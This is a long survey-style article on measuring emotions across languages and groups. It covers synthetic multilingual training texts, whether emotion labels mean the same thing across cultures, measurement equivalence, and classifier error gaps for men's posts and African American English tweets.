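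Machine translation lets researchers use an English classifier on posts in any language that a translation system handles well. One competition team, Ozemi, translated nearly all the datasets into a common language with Google Translate, but had to use a different model for Emakhuwa and Nigerian Pidgin. It came second in Track C for isiXhosa, scoring 0.315 to the winner's 0.443. Translation helps least in the languages with the fewest labels because, as Bianchi and colleagues point out, translation tools often don't cover African languages or are unreliable for them.

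### Artificial posts in 23 languages

Borisov tried to avoid both problems in April 2026 with the artificial texts described earlier. The dataset has 50,000 texts in each of 23 languages, including Swahili, Punjabi and Vietnamese. The prompts asked for situations that fit each culture, such as obligations to superiors in Japanese or family life in Spanish. For Hindi, Arabic and several other languages, at least a tenth of the texts are in Latin letters. These precautions are sensible, although culture-specific prompts can also fill the data with stereotypes. Programs filtered the texts and checked the labels, but no people reviewed them.

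Borisov tested the models on real posts in only three of the 23 languages. The table shows the micro-F1 of the best model, XLM-R-large, calculated only for the emotions that both label schemes contain.

| Test texts | Micro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Artificial texts, 23 languages | 0.87 |
| English Reddit comments (GoEmotions) | 0.53 |
| Arabic tweets | 0.50 |
| Spanish tweets | 0.47 |
| English tweets | 0.44 |

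Borisov attributes most of the drop to the models assigning several emotions where the reference has only one. That explanation is plausible for GoEmotions but weak for the tweets. Piccolo and colleagues removed 5,237 texts that expressed more than one of their four emotions, and most of those texts came from the same collection of tweets.

Borisov also found that the model ranks the possible emotions for English tweets about as well as a classifier built for English. But a study that counts emotions also needs a suitable threshold, and setting one requires labelled posts from the source being studied. The artificial texts could also make a classifier detect emotions too often, because only 8% of them are neutral, compared with half of the Swahili texts in BRIGHTER.

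The published scores for the other 20 languages are based entirely on artificial texts. Swahili, at least, would be easy to check, since one of the models is public and BRIGHTER includes 1,656 labelled Swahili test texts.

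## Do emotion labels mean the same thing in different cultures?

Even if a classifier is equally accurate in Swahili and Spanish, its counts of sad posts can be compared only if "sadness" means the same thing to the people who write and label posts in both languages.

### Feeling, display and categories

Suppose a classifier that makes no mistakes finds sadness in 10% of the posts from one country and 5% of those from another. People in the second country may feel sad less often. They may feel sad as often but show it less. Or they may divide emotions differently and have another name for some of what people in the first country call sadness. The table shows how each difference alone could halve the count.

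| | Posts by people who feel sad | Share of these that show it | Share of those that local readers call "sadness" | Posts labelled *sadness* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First country | 20% | 50% | 100% | 10% |
| Second country, less sadness felt | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |
| Second country, less sadness shown | 20% | 25% | 100% | 5% |
| Second country, different categories | 20% | 50% | 50% | 5% |

People in different countries can feel differently about the same event. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) described 400 events without naming any emotion and asked at least five native speakers in each of six countries how they would feel. The majority answer for not tipping a waiter was guilt in the United States, Mexico, Ethiopia and India, but no particular emotion in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. If their parents arranged a marriage without asking them, most Americans and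 Emiratis said they would feel angry, while the majority answer in the other four countries was no particular emotion. People were imagining these events, so their real reactions might differ.

Cultures also have *display rules*, which are norms about when and how to show an emotion. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in four everyday situations. Latin Americans said they would express emotions that connect people, such as friendliness and guilt, more strongly than emotions that assert the individual, such as pride and anger. European Americans reported the reverse. Infrequent expressions of guilt in European Americans' posts would therefore be weak evidence that they seldom feel guilty.

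The third difference is in vocabulary. Jackson, Watts and colleagues (2019), in *Emotion semantics show both cultural variation and universal structure*, give the examples of Persian, which has one word, *ænduh*, for both grief and regret, and a dialect of Dargwa, a language of the Caucasus, which uses *dard* for both grief and anxiety. Belay and colleagues mention that Tahitian has no direct word for sadness and Amharic has no exact word for surprise. Annotators who label Amharic posts for surprise therefore have to work with an approximation.

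Cultures also differ in which emotions they value. According to research that Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite, Western cultures favour energetic pleasant states such as excitement, while East Asian cultures favour quiet ones such as calm. GoEmotions has a label for excitement but none for calm, so a classifier trained on its labels could miss much of the calm expressed in Japanese posts. It is unclear how much it would miss, since people may value calm without posting about it.

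### Basic or constructed emotions?

Psychologists disagree about whether any list of emotions could fit every culture. Basic emotion theorists such as Ekman hold that anger and fear evolved in all humans. *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, an essay in Emotion Researcher by supporters of the theory, describes emotions as ways of responding to threats and opportunities that mattered in evolution, such as an adversary or a crying child. On this view, languages have words for anger because people everywhere get angry. People may hide their anger to follow display rules, their culture's norms for showing emotion, but the label should still fit what they feel.

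In *The theory of constructed emotion* (2016), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett objects that scientists have searched the brain for categories taken from folk psychology. She proposes that the brain interprets sensations from the body and the outside world using concepts learned from experience and from other people. Someone with a racing heart before a speech might experience it as fear or as excitement, depending on the situation and the concepts available. *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, a recent introduction to such theories, adds that these concepts are those of a person's own culture. If so, using the same emotion labels for every culture may impose one culture's categories on the others.

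Experiments have given conflicting results on whether emotions are universal. Jackson and colleagues describe an early study in which people in a remote part of Papua New Guinea matched posed faces to emotional situations about as often as North Americans did. Later fieldwork in small societies found much more variation. Studies that trained participants first or made them choose from a fixed list tended to find universal emotions, while studies with fewer constraints found more differences.

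Emotion datasets have the same problem when annotators must choose from a fixed list of six emotions. Their agreement doesn't show that they would have come up with those six themselves. Researchers could check this with little extra work by first letting some annotators describe posts in their own words.

A third position rejects parts of both theories. In an abstract on the website of the company Hume AI, Keltner, Brooks and Cowen argue that people have more than 20 distinct kinds of emotion, which blend into one another. This view is consistent with using a long list of labels and allowing several per post. Cowen also helped create GoEmotions.

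Researchers can count emotions without settling this dispute. "Anger" can be a useful label even if anger is not innate, provided that people in every group apply it to the same kinds of posts. That condition has to be tested with evidence, and the two theories differ mainly in how surprising it would be if groups applied the label differently.

### Emotion words in 2,474 languages

Jackson and colleagues looked for such evidence in vocabulary. They used *colexification*, where a language has one word for two concepts, as Persian does for grief and regret. Concepts that share a word in many languages usually seem similar to speakers. They collected shared words for 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages, built a network for each of 20 language families, and identified clusters of closely linked emotions in each network.

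The emotion clusters differed widely between language families. Anxiety was close to fear in the Tai-Kadai languages of Southeast Asia and southern China, but closer to grief and regret in the Austroasiatic family, which includes Vietnamese. Anger was linked to envy in one family and to hate and pride in another. On a scale where 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no more similarity than chance, pairs of families averaged 0.09 for emotions and 0.35 for colours. The emotion average is low partly because some networks had few links. When the team kept only pairs of families with clearly similar clusters, the averages were 0.22 for emotions and 0.41 for colours.

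Language families that were geographically closer had somewhat more similar clusters of emotion concepts, with a correlation of about 0.3. Jackson and colleagues think this supports the idea that people learn emotion concepts from one another, since neighbours have had more contact and often share ancestors.

Almost everywhere, languages separated emotions mainly by *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *activation* (how much they stir up the body). Four other dimensions, including dominance and certainty, explained far less. Even valence had exceptions, as some Austronesian languages have one word for both pity and love.

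Using one word for two ideas doesn't prove that speakers confuse them. *From Text to Thought* gives the example of "funny", which means both "humorous" and "odd", though English speakers can tell the two apart. The study also describes whole language families, so it can't show whether German and Spanish speakers use their words for "anger" differently. It does suggest that comparing how pleasant posts are across languages is safer than comparing how anxious they are.

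### Do multilingual models erase the differences?

Cross-lingual transfer works because a multilingual model gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. In *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023) suspected that this pulls the vectors for other languages' emotion words towards those for English. They put 271 emotion words into phrases such as "I feel joy", machine-translated the phrases into Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, and obtained their vectors. Vectors from two models can't be compared directly, so the team compared the distances between emotions within each model. If joy is close to elation and far from anger in both models, the two sets of distances correlate.

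The table shows how closely the arrangement of emotions in each language matched the English one. The first column of figures uses a separate model for each language, and the second uses XLM-R for all of them.

| Language | Separate models | One multilingual model |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| Japanese | 0.06 | 0.49 |

The English arrangement was fairly similar in the English-only model and XLM-R (0.76), while the other languages changed much more (0.32 to 0.38). Havaldar and colleagues conclude that multilingual models anchor other languages to English. That is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the separate models had learned from different kinds of text, which could also make their arrangements differ. The team also had no human ratings of how similar joy and *alegría* should be.

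A second experiment tested what chatbots had learned about culture. The team asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 questions such as how they would feel if guests kept their shoes on indoors. The questions were either in English and named a country, or in that country's language. Two volunteers per language rated how well the answers matched what a native speaker would say. English answers scored highest. Answers in Chinese and Japanese scored lower than English answers about living in China or Japan. When the question, in Japanese, was about confronting a friend at the friend's home, GPT-4's answer described it as fun and exciting. The study was small, with 19 questions and eight raters, and both models are long out of date.

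Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, studied the internal activity of two open LLMs, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, in English and Chinese. They used a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into thousands of simpler features and picked out those that responded to words associated with 26 emotions. They then used these features to predict people's ratings of the pleasantness and activation of 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features that the two languages shared predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together. A predictor trained on one language also worked on the other, though less well.

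The two findings hardly conflict. Wu and colleagues tested valence and activation, the same dimensions that Jackson and colleagues found in nearly every language family. A model can learn that "funeral" is unpleasant in both English and Chinese without learning when a Chinese speaker would express shame. Havaldar and colleagues examined these finer distinctions in older models. The newer paper's title is also broader than evidence from two languages can support. Neither team tested whether a model labels posts correctly.

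### Newer tests of cultural knowledge

Belay and colleagues tested whether LLMs could predict the majority answers in their six countries. GPT-4 matched the majority for 64% of events in Mexico and 40% in India when it was prompted in English to answer as a resident of the country. Naming the country raised its accuracy by at most six percentage points. It predicted guilt about the missing tip and anger about the arranged marriage in all six countries.

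Some of the higher scores are also less impressive than they look because "neutral" was such a common answer. The best result for Germany was 72%, but the German majority answer was "neutral" for 87% of events, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have beaten every model. This also affects the comparison of countries. Germany and the United Arab Emirates gave the same answer for 55% of events, the joint highest agreement. But 58% of the Emirati answers were neutral, so the two countries would match on "neutral" for about 50% of events by chance (0.87 × 0.58).

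*Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) varied the country of both the writer and the reader. It used 5,250 descriptions from a survey in which students in 15 countries described a situation where they had felt each of seven emotions. Six LLMs read each description in English and chose among the seven emotions while playing a person from each of the 15 countries.

GPT-4o's accuracy depended much more on the writer's country than on the nationality it was told to play. Its average accuracy ranged from 62% for events from China to 80% for events from Austria and Malawi, but only from 72% to 75% across roles. Playing a Chinese person raised its accuracy on Chinese events to 67%. For other countries, matching the role to the writer's nationality hardly helped, and GPT-4o was most accurate on events from Malawi when it played an Indian. All the texts were in English,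 so poor knowledge of Chinese can't explain the gap. Differences in how people feel or show emotions could explain it, but so could poor translations. The role-playing is also weak evidence of how real readers from these countries would differ.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the survey of European and Latin Americans to six LLMs, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When playing European Americans, all six expressed friendliness and guilt more strongly than pride and anger, the reverse of the human pattern. Models playing Mexicans and Chileans matched human responses better when the questions were in English than in Spanish.

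The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On the six-point scale, Americans' answers varied as much as if they had used 4.9 points equally often, compared with 2.8 for the average model. Running an LLM several times is therefore a poor substitute for a panel of annotators from the culture concerned. However, the test asked models to play a role, and a model that does this badly may still recognize pride in an American's post. None of the models in these tests is among the strongest available in late 2026, so their scores may understate how well current models would do.

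### Labels from 15 African languages

Comparing labels from existing datasets can look like a direct way to study culture. Ahmad, Dudy and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Nuances in Emotion Perception Across 15 African Languages*, did this with human labels from BRIGHTER and related collections. They found large differences, even between closely related languages:

| Language | Negative | Positive | Neutral |
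|---|---|---|---|
| Nigerian Pidgin | 55.3% | 37.2% | 7.5% |
| Igbo | 51.3% | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Yoruba | 13.4% | 21.2% | 65.4% |
| isiZulu | 12.5% | 15.3% | 72.3% |
| isiXhosa | 9.1% | 66.2% | 24.6% |
| Mozambican Portuguese | 20.2% | 23.5% | 56.2% |
| Emakhuwa | 20.2% | 23.5% | 56.3% |

Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the high shares of negative texts in most Nigerian languages reflect hostile discussion on Nigerian social media. But the Yoruba texts in BRIGHTER are news, while the Igbo ones include tweets, so the gap between these two languages may be due more to news writing than to culture. The team also warns that headlines probably inflate the share of neutral texts.

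The contrast between isiZulu and isiXhosa is harder to explain, because the languages are very similar and the texts came from the same source. The way the team grouped emotions may partly explain it. The team counted surprise as positive, although surprise occurred with sadness about twice as often as with joy in the data. A headline about a shocking accident could therefore count as positive. Different annotators may also have disagreed about whether mild emotion counted as emotion at all.

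The last two rows are almost identical because the Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Portuguese ones. The match is so close that the labels may have been copied from the Portuguese texts. If so, the match isn't evidence that speakers of the two languages read emotions in the same way.

### What would make the labels comparable?

Psychologists face the same problem when they give a questionnaire in several countries. They speak of *measurement equivalence* when the same score means the same thing in every group. They usually distinguish three levels, which are easiest to understand with thermometers:

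- **Same thing measured (configural equivalence).** Both instruments measure temperature, and neither responds to humidity instead. For a classifier, the sadness score must reflect sadness in both languages, not sadness in one and tiredness in the other.
- **Same unit (metric equivalence).** A degree Celsius and a kelvin are the same size, so a rise of five means the same on both scales. If an equal increase in sadness raises the score equally in two countries, researchers can compare changes, such as the effect of an earthquake on each.
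- **Same starting point (scalar equivalence).** Celsius and kelvin fail here, since 20 °C is 293 K. Researchers can say that one country's posts are sadder only if equally sad posts get the same score in both.

Suppose a classifier's average score in country g is

score<sub>g</sub> = a<sub>g</sub> + b<sub>g</sub> × sadness

The second level requires b to be the same in both countries, and the third requires a to be the same too. Suppose b is 0.5 in both countries, but a is 0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Posts with a true sadness of 0.4 then score 0.30 in the first country and 0.40 in the second, so the second country's posts look a third sadder even though their true sadness is the same. If true sadness then rises by 0.2 in both countries, both scores rise by 0.10, so comparing the changes would still give the correct result.

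High accuracy in each language doesn't show that emotion labels mean the same thing across cultures, because each test compares the classifier with local annotators. In Belay and colleagues' data, the majority answer was anger for 21.5% of events in Mexico and for at most 13% in Germany. A classifier that reproduced both sets of answers perfectly would have an F1 of 1 in each country and would report more anger in Mexico, although the events were the same. Those scores wouldn't show whether Mexicans feel angrier about the events or Germans reserve the label for stronger feelings and choose "neutral" for mild irritation.

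### Testing a classifier for equivalence

Researchers can start with matched posts, which have the same content in two languages, and annotators should label each version from scratch. Belay and colleagues did this by translating their events before anyone had labelled them, whereas the Hindi part of XLM-EMO carries its labels over from English. The translations also need careful checking, because in one study that Belay and colleagues cite, about half of the machine translations from English into Chinese failed to preserve the emotion.

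Translating in both directions helps to separate the classifier's bias from the translator's. Suppose Japanese translations score 0.10 lower for sadness than their English originals, while English translations score the same as their Japanese originals. If translation weakens the emotion equally in both directions, it lowers the score by 0.05, and the classifier scores Japanese 0.05 lower than equally sad English. Only the classifier's bias would affect a comparison of untranslated posts.

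Bilingual annotators can label both versions of a post, so the reader stays the same while the language changes. If they see equal sadness in both but the classifier doesn't, the classifier is probably at fault. They should see the versions weeks apart so that they don't just repeat their first answer from memory. However, bilingual people may read posts differently from people who know only one of the languages, particularly if they have lived abroad.

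Matched posts say nothing about what people in each country normally write. For that, insiders and outsiders can label the same ordinary posts, as researchers have done with posts in African American English. Suppose German and Indian annotators each label a random sample of English-language posts from both countries, and find anger at these rates:

| | German annotators | Indian annotators |
|---|---|---|
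| German posts | 10% | 20% |
| Indian posts | 15% | 30% |

If each country's annotators had labelled only their own posts, anger would have seemed three times as common in India (30% against 10%). When either group labels both sets of posts, anger is only 1.5 times as common in the Indian ones. The remaining factor of two arises because the Indian annotators apply the label twice as often to the same posts. Real results will rarely be this consistent. If outsiders miss local irony or slang, the gap between the annotators will differ between the two sets of posts, and no single correction will remove it.

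Labels from the people who wrote the posts would provide another check. If Indian writers say they expressed anger in 30% of their posts and German annotators label fewer of those posts as angry, the annotators are probably missing some of it. If the writers also report what they felt, researchers can begin to separate what people feel from what they express. Researchers still can't assume that both groups mean the same thing by "anger", so it helps to ask the writers to rate a few fixed examples as well, such as a friend arriving an hour late.

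## Do classifiers make more errors on some groups writing in the same language?

People who share a language can differ in grammar, slang and how openly they name their feelings. If a classifier misses more of the sadness in men's posts than in women's, a count of sad posts will understate men's sadness relative to women's. Two recent studies tested for such gaps in English, one using posts by men and women and the other using tweets in African American English. Most earlier tests only checked whether a classifier reacts to words that refer to a group.

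### Swapping names and pronouns

For *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018) created the Equity Evaluation Corpus, 8,640 English sentences built from eleven templates. The sentences form pairs such as "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry", which should get the same anger score. At least three quarters of the 219 systems tested consistently gave higher scores to sentences about one gender. Most systems also rated sentences with African American first names higher for anger, fear and sadness, and sentences with European American names higher for joy. The differences averaged at most about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the largest single difference was 0.34.

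Nobody wrote the test sentences to express a feeling, and the person mentioned in a sentence may not be its writer. A woman can write "my husband is furious", and a man can write "I'm furious" without revealing his gender. A classifier could therefore get a perfect score on the test and still miss much of the anger in men's posts. Kiritchenko and Mohammad note that they did not compare accuracy on texts written by different groups.

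Newer tests of this kind are more varied, but they still don't measure a model's accuracy on text written by people from different groups. *BTC-SAM* (2025) uses LLMs to write the sentence pairs. In one pair, the couple sipping tea on a porch is elderly in one sentence and teenage in the other. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) had a Llama model identify emotions while playing people of different genders, races and ages. This tests how the model portrays such people interpreting emotions.

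### 1.7 million posts by men and women

Classifiers could plausibly make more errors on women's posts or on men's. Women are underrepresented in many training datasets, which could make a model worse at classifying their posts. Men tend to express emotions less openly and to find their feelings harder to describe, which could make their posts harder to classify. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) preregistered both hypotheses, recording them and the planned analysis in advance.

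The study used posts from TalkLife, a peer-support network where users attach a mood tag to what they write. The dataset had 1,711,514 posts from 2011 to 2019 by 146,883 users who had given their gender as male or female. The study grouped 16 of the 64 mood tags into sadness, anger, fear, affection and happiness.

The classifiers had different label schemes, so the team converted every answer to positive, negative or neutral. A post tagged "Angry" therefore counted as correctly classified even if the model labelled it as sadness. The study measured two kinds of error:

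- **Valence error:** the classifier gives the opposite sentiment, such as positive for a post tagged "Sad".
- **Salience error:** the classifier gives neutral for a post with an emotional tag.

If R is the number of correct answers, W the number with the opposite sentiment and N the number of neutral ones, then

valence error = W / (R + W)

salience error = N / (R + N)

Suppose a classifier labels 60 of 100 sad posts negative, 15 positive and 25 neutral. The valence error, which excludes the neutral labels, is 15/75, or 20%. The salience error, which excludes the positive labels, is 25/85, or 29%. The total error is 40%, not the sum of these two rates, because they have different denominators.

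The preregistered part of the study covered six neural models and three methods based on word lists. The table shows how often their valence errors were significantly higher for men.

| Level of comparison | Comparisons | Significantly more errors for men |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentiment | 18 | 18 |
| Five emotions | 45 | 43 |
| 16 mood tags | 144 | 115 |

Errors were not significantly higher for women in any comparison. Smirnov and colleagues also tried nine LLMs with 8 to 30 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. All nine made more errors of both kinds on men's posts. These results are exploratory because the LLMs were not in the preregistered plan, and all received the same prompt. To protect users' privacy, the team ran the models on its own computers, which ruled out the large commercial ones.

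The consistency across methods (18 of 18) is impressive but less decisive than it sounds, because all the classifiers classified the same posts, and an oddity in those posts would affect every result. The significance test also treated each post as independent, although the average user contributed almost 12. With 1.7 million posts, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance.

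### How much could the gap distort a comparison?

Smirnov and colleagues express the size as a *bias attribution factor*. Suppose the same share f of women's and men's posts expresses an emotion. The classifier misses a share e of these posts by women and a larger share, e + d, of those by men. It therefore detects the emotion in f(1 − e) of women's posts and f(1 − e − d) of men's. The factor is the relative difference between the two:

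k = f(1 − e) / [f(1 − e − d)] − 1 = (1 − e) / (1 − e − d) − 1

The true share f cancels out. If e is 0.30 and d is 0.05, k is 0.70 / 0.65 − 1, or 7.7%. Women would seem to express the emotion 7.7% more often than men, even though the true shares are equal.

The factor exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of model and mood tag and reached about 50% in the worst cases. Averaged over the models, it was highest for "Excited" (23.7%), "Furious" (16.6%) and "Lonely" (15.5%), and lowest for "Annoyed" (3.8%).

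These percentages apply to a comparison of a group made up entirely of women with one made up entirely of men. Most studies compare mixed groups, such as the users of two platforms. If men write a share m<sub>1</sub> of the posts in the first group and m<sub>2</sub> in the second, the spurious difference is

(1 − e − m<sub>1</sub>d) / (1 − e − m<sub>2</sub>d) − 1

With e = 0.30 and d = 0.05 again, two groups that are 40% and 60% men would differ by only 1.5% (0.68 / 0.67 − 1). The table applies the same calculation to larger factors.

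| Case | All women and all men | 20% and 80% men | 40% and 60% men |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.30, d = 0.05 | 7.7% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| "Excited", average of all models | 23.7% | 13.6% | 4.3% |
| Worst combinations of model and tag | 50% | 27% | 8% |

For comparison, Smirnov and colleagues cite a 40% rise in sadness in the United States after the death of the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Even in the worst case, an increase in the share of men from 40% to 60% could not produce a change that large, though it could easily account for a difference of a few per cent between two groups.

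The formula also leaves out false positives. If women and men each wrote 1,000 posts, and 100 in each set were angry, the classifier would find 70 of the women's angry posts and 65 of the men's at the error rates above. If it also wrongly marked 10% of the other 900 posts in each set as angry, the totals would be 160 and 155, a difference of 3.2% instead of 7.7%. If that false positive rate were 11% for men only, their total would be 164, and men would look slightly angrier than women.

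The TalkLife results can't show which of these cases is realistic. All 16 tags describe emotions, so the dataset has no neutral posts for measuring how often a classifier wrongly detects emotion. Valence errors do add another kind of false positive, because a man's sad post that the classifier labels as positive raises the count of happy posts by men.

### Do men write differently or use the tags differently?

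A mood tag records how the writer feels, which the text may not show. A man who tags a post "Lonely" might write only "anyone up for a game later?" A classifier that labels the post neutral would miss the emotion he felt, but the label is reasonable for the text. If men write more posts like this than women do, classifiers would have higher error rates on men's posts without being worse at detecting the emotions men express. The study's title refers to emotions "expressed by men", but its evidence is stronger for emotions that men reported.

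Men and women may also choose tags differently. "Furious" and "Angry" describe similar feelings, yet the average bias attribution factor is 16.6% for "Furious" and 5.3% for "Angry". If the only difference were that men write about anger less explicitly, the two figures should be closer. Perhaps more men use "Furious" as a joke, or for posts about something else. Readers could check this by labelling posts that men and women had given the same tag, without knowing the writers' gender.

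Smirnov and colleagues ran a related check on enISEAR, a dataset of 1,001 short descriptions of emotional events from *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (Troiano, Padó and Klinger, 2019). Troiano and colleagues asked people in the UK and Ireland to complete sentences such as "I felt joy when…". They then removed the emotion word, and five annotators guessed which of seven emotions the writer had felt. The reference label is the emotion named in the prompt, so it does not depend on how writers choose tags.

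In Smirnov and colleagues' study, annotators chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of their answers for men's descriptions and 23.6% for women's. With a majority vote for each description, the error rates were 23.4% for men's and 18.2% for women's. The gap in the majority-vote results is only just statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0 to 10 percentage points.

The mix of emotions does not explain the gap. Men wrote 423 of the descriptions and women wrote 578, and both groups covered each emotion in similar proportions. A slightly smaller share of the men's descriptions were about shame and disgust, which annotators found hardest, so the men's descriptions should have been about one percentage point easier. Troiano and colleagues also collected 1,001 descriptions in German, 783 of them by men, which would allow the same check in a second language.

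Smirnov and colleagues suspect that annotators misread men's posts and that classifiers learn these mistakes from the labels. The enISEAR result fits that explanation, but it fits equally well with a simpler one, that men's texts contain fewer clues to emotion for both people and programs. The word-list results favour the simpler explanation, because word lists don't learn from labelled posts but still made more valence errors on men's posts.

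*Gender bias in sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018) tested a word-list method on TripAdvisor reviews of hotels and restaurants by UK residents and concluded that men's sentiment is harder to detect because it is less explicit. A companion study of such reviews, *Gender bias in machine learning for sentiment analysis* (Thelwall, 2018), trained models to predict the star rating each reviewer had given. The models were more accurate on women's reviews in almost every test. Training on one gender alone helped less than adding more reviews by both, so a shortage of men's texts was probably not the main problem.

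The gap therefore seems real, at least for sentiment, though its size on ordinary social media is uncertain. People join TalkLife to discuss their feelings, and men who join may write more openly than other men. Differences in post length or topic could also account for some of the gap in errors, because the comparison did not adjust for them.

### African American English

Classifiers can also find emotion that isn't there. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, studied this in African American English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. In "they be working", for example, "be" means that they usually work, not that they are working now. Many African Americans don't use the dialect, and some people who aren't African American do.

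The team collected 2.7 million tweets that people had posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014. The authors' race was unknown, so the researchers measured the wording instead. They scored every tweet for features such as the habitual "be", "ain't", a missing "is" or "are", and certain slang words. They rescaled each feature to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the results to get the tweet's *dialect density*:

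density = (1/K) × Σ<sub>k</sub> (x<sub>k</sub> − min<sub>k</sub>) / (max<sub>k</sub> − min<sub>k</sub>)

K is the number of features and x<sub>k</sub> is the tweet's score on feature k. A density of 0.07 or more counted as high. Density had a correlation of 0.68 with the African American share of the population where people posted the tweets, which suggests that it reflects actual use of the dialect.

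Twelve annotators labelled 875 tweets for seven emotions. About half of the tweets had high dialect density. Three annotators were African American speakers of the dialect (insiders), and nine did not speak it (outsiders). The study used only the insiders' labels for the high-density tweets and all annotators' labels for the rest, which represented General American English.

SpanEmo, the BERT-based classifier described earlier, wrongly marked as angry 25% of the tweets without anger in General American English and 60% of those in African American English. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, had a lower overall false positive rate, about 12%, but its rate was 2.8 times as high for African American English as for General American. This ratio was 2.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on GoEmotions and 2.6 for Latimer, a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on texts that include oral histories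 and folk tales from many communities.

GPT-4o mini also wrongly detected disgust 2.9 times as often in African American English and missed joy four times as often. These differences were not visible in its average scores across all emotions. Average precision was 0.57 on the high-density tweets and 0.55 on the whole sample, while average recall was 0.69 and 0.70.

SpanEmo's rates of 25% and 60% are partly due to a low threshold. Dorn and colleagues counted an emotion as present if its score was at least 0.05, a tenth of the usual 0.5. A higher threshold could change the gap between the two rates. However, GPT-4o mini outputs labels instead of scores, so its errors cannot be due to the threshold.

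### Could the labelling rules have produced the gap?

Different people labelled the two sets of tweets, which alone could create a difference in measured errors. If insiders missed anger that a classifier correctly detected, it would count as a false positive. This is a real risk because there were few insiders. Two people labelled 76% of the high-density tweets, and a single person labelled the other 24%. Tweets outside the high-density set had 3.4 annotators each on average.

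Overlooked anger is unlikely to explain the whole gap, though. SpanEmo marked 91% of the angry tweets as angry. Suppose its true false positive rate was 25% in both dialects, and a share s of the tweets that insiders labelled as not angry were in fact angry. The apparent false positive rate would then be

0.25 × (1 − s) + 0.91 × s

This equals 0.60 only if s is 0.53, which would mean the insiders overlooked anger in more than half of the tweets they labelled as free of it. Mistakes on that scale are hard to believe, because the insiders agreed well on anger (a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outsiders).

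The choice of annotators may even have reduced the gap for anger. Insiders found more anger than outsiders did in both sets of tweets. If insiders alone had labelled the General American tweets, some of SpanEmo's apparent false positives there would probably have counted as correct, and its rate would have fallen below 25%. For disgust, the choice of annotators probably widened the gap, because outsiders found more disgust than insiders did in the high-density tweets, and using insiders' labels there raised the classifiers' measured false positive rates.

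The best remedy would be to have the same insiders and outsiders label every tweet, as in the earlier example of German and Indian annotators. Insiders' labels would still record perceived emotion, which Li and colleagues found often differs from what the author meant.

### Swearing and neighbourhoods

Words that offend in one community can be friendly in another. Dorn and colleagues give the example of "You're a fool", which White readers may take as an insult but which is often banter among African Americans. To see which wording influenced the labels, the team used linear regression to predict each annotator's and each model's labels from the dialect features. These features included the n-word, which many speakers use without hostility, and "-ass", as in "some random-ass bar". The table shows the average strength of the statistically significant associations between these features and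 the emotion labels.

| Feature | Insiders | Outsiders | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| "-ass" | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

The models relied on these words somewhat more than insiders did, which supports the view that they misclassify familiar language as hostile. But the evidence is weaker for GPT-4o mini, since dialect features explained 17% of the variation in its anger labels, compared with 20% for insiders and 27% for SpanEmo. GPT-4o mini still had the largest ratio of false positives for anger, so swearing is probably not the only cause of these errors.

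Swearing and dialect are also hard to separate because the measure of dialect density includes two profane features. Tweets with high density therefore tend to contain more swearing, whatever their grammar. A better test would compare tweets with and without swear words in each dialect, or remove the swear words and see whether the labels change.

Dorn and colleagues also applied the classifiers to the full collection and compared neighbourhoods. The larger a neighbourhood's African American population, the more anger the models tended to detect (a median correlation of 0.27) and the less joy (−0.10). For the White population, the correlations were −0.51 for anger and 0.27 for joy. They warn that such results could reinforce the stereotype of the angry Black person.

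These correlations don't show how much of the pattern is due to error, because nobody labelled the full collection. The published error rates for the 875 tweets imply that nearly half of the high-density tweets had angry reference labels, compared with roughly one in eight of the others. Some of the difference between neighbourhoods may therefore reflect what people tweeted rather than classifier error. That difference would still be poor evidence of how angry the residents were, because people choose what to tweet and may tweet away from home.

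The study provides limited evidence about current posts. Slang has changed since 2014, Los Angeles has its own form of the dialect, and three people can't represent all its speakers. Much stronger models have also been developed since.

Newer models may still have this problem. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six open LLMs with 14 to 70 billion parameters continue a text. All six favoured standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this preference most strongly. The study did not test emotion, but a model that tends to replace dialect with standard English may well misread the dialect's tone.

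### Region, age and second-language writers

Accuracy also varies between national varieties of English, at least for sentiment. *BESSTIE* (Srirag, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) collected Google reviews and Reddit comments from Australia, India and Britain. The researchers fine-tuned nine models separately on each variety and tested each model on the variety it was trained on. The table shows the average macro-F1.

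| Task | Australian | Indian | British |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of Google reviews | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment of Reddit comments | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
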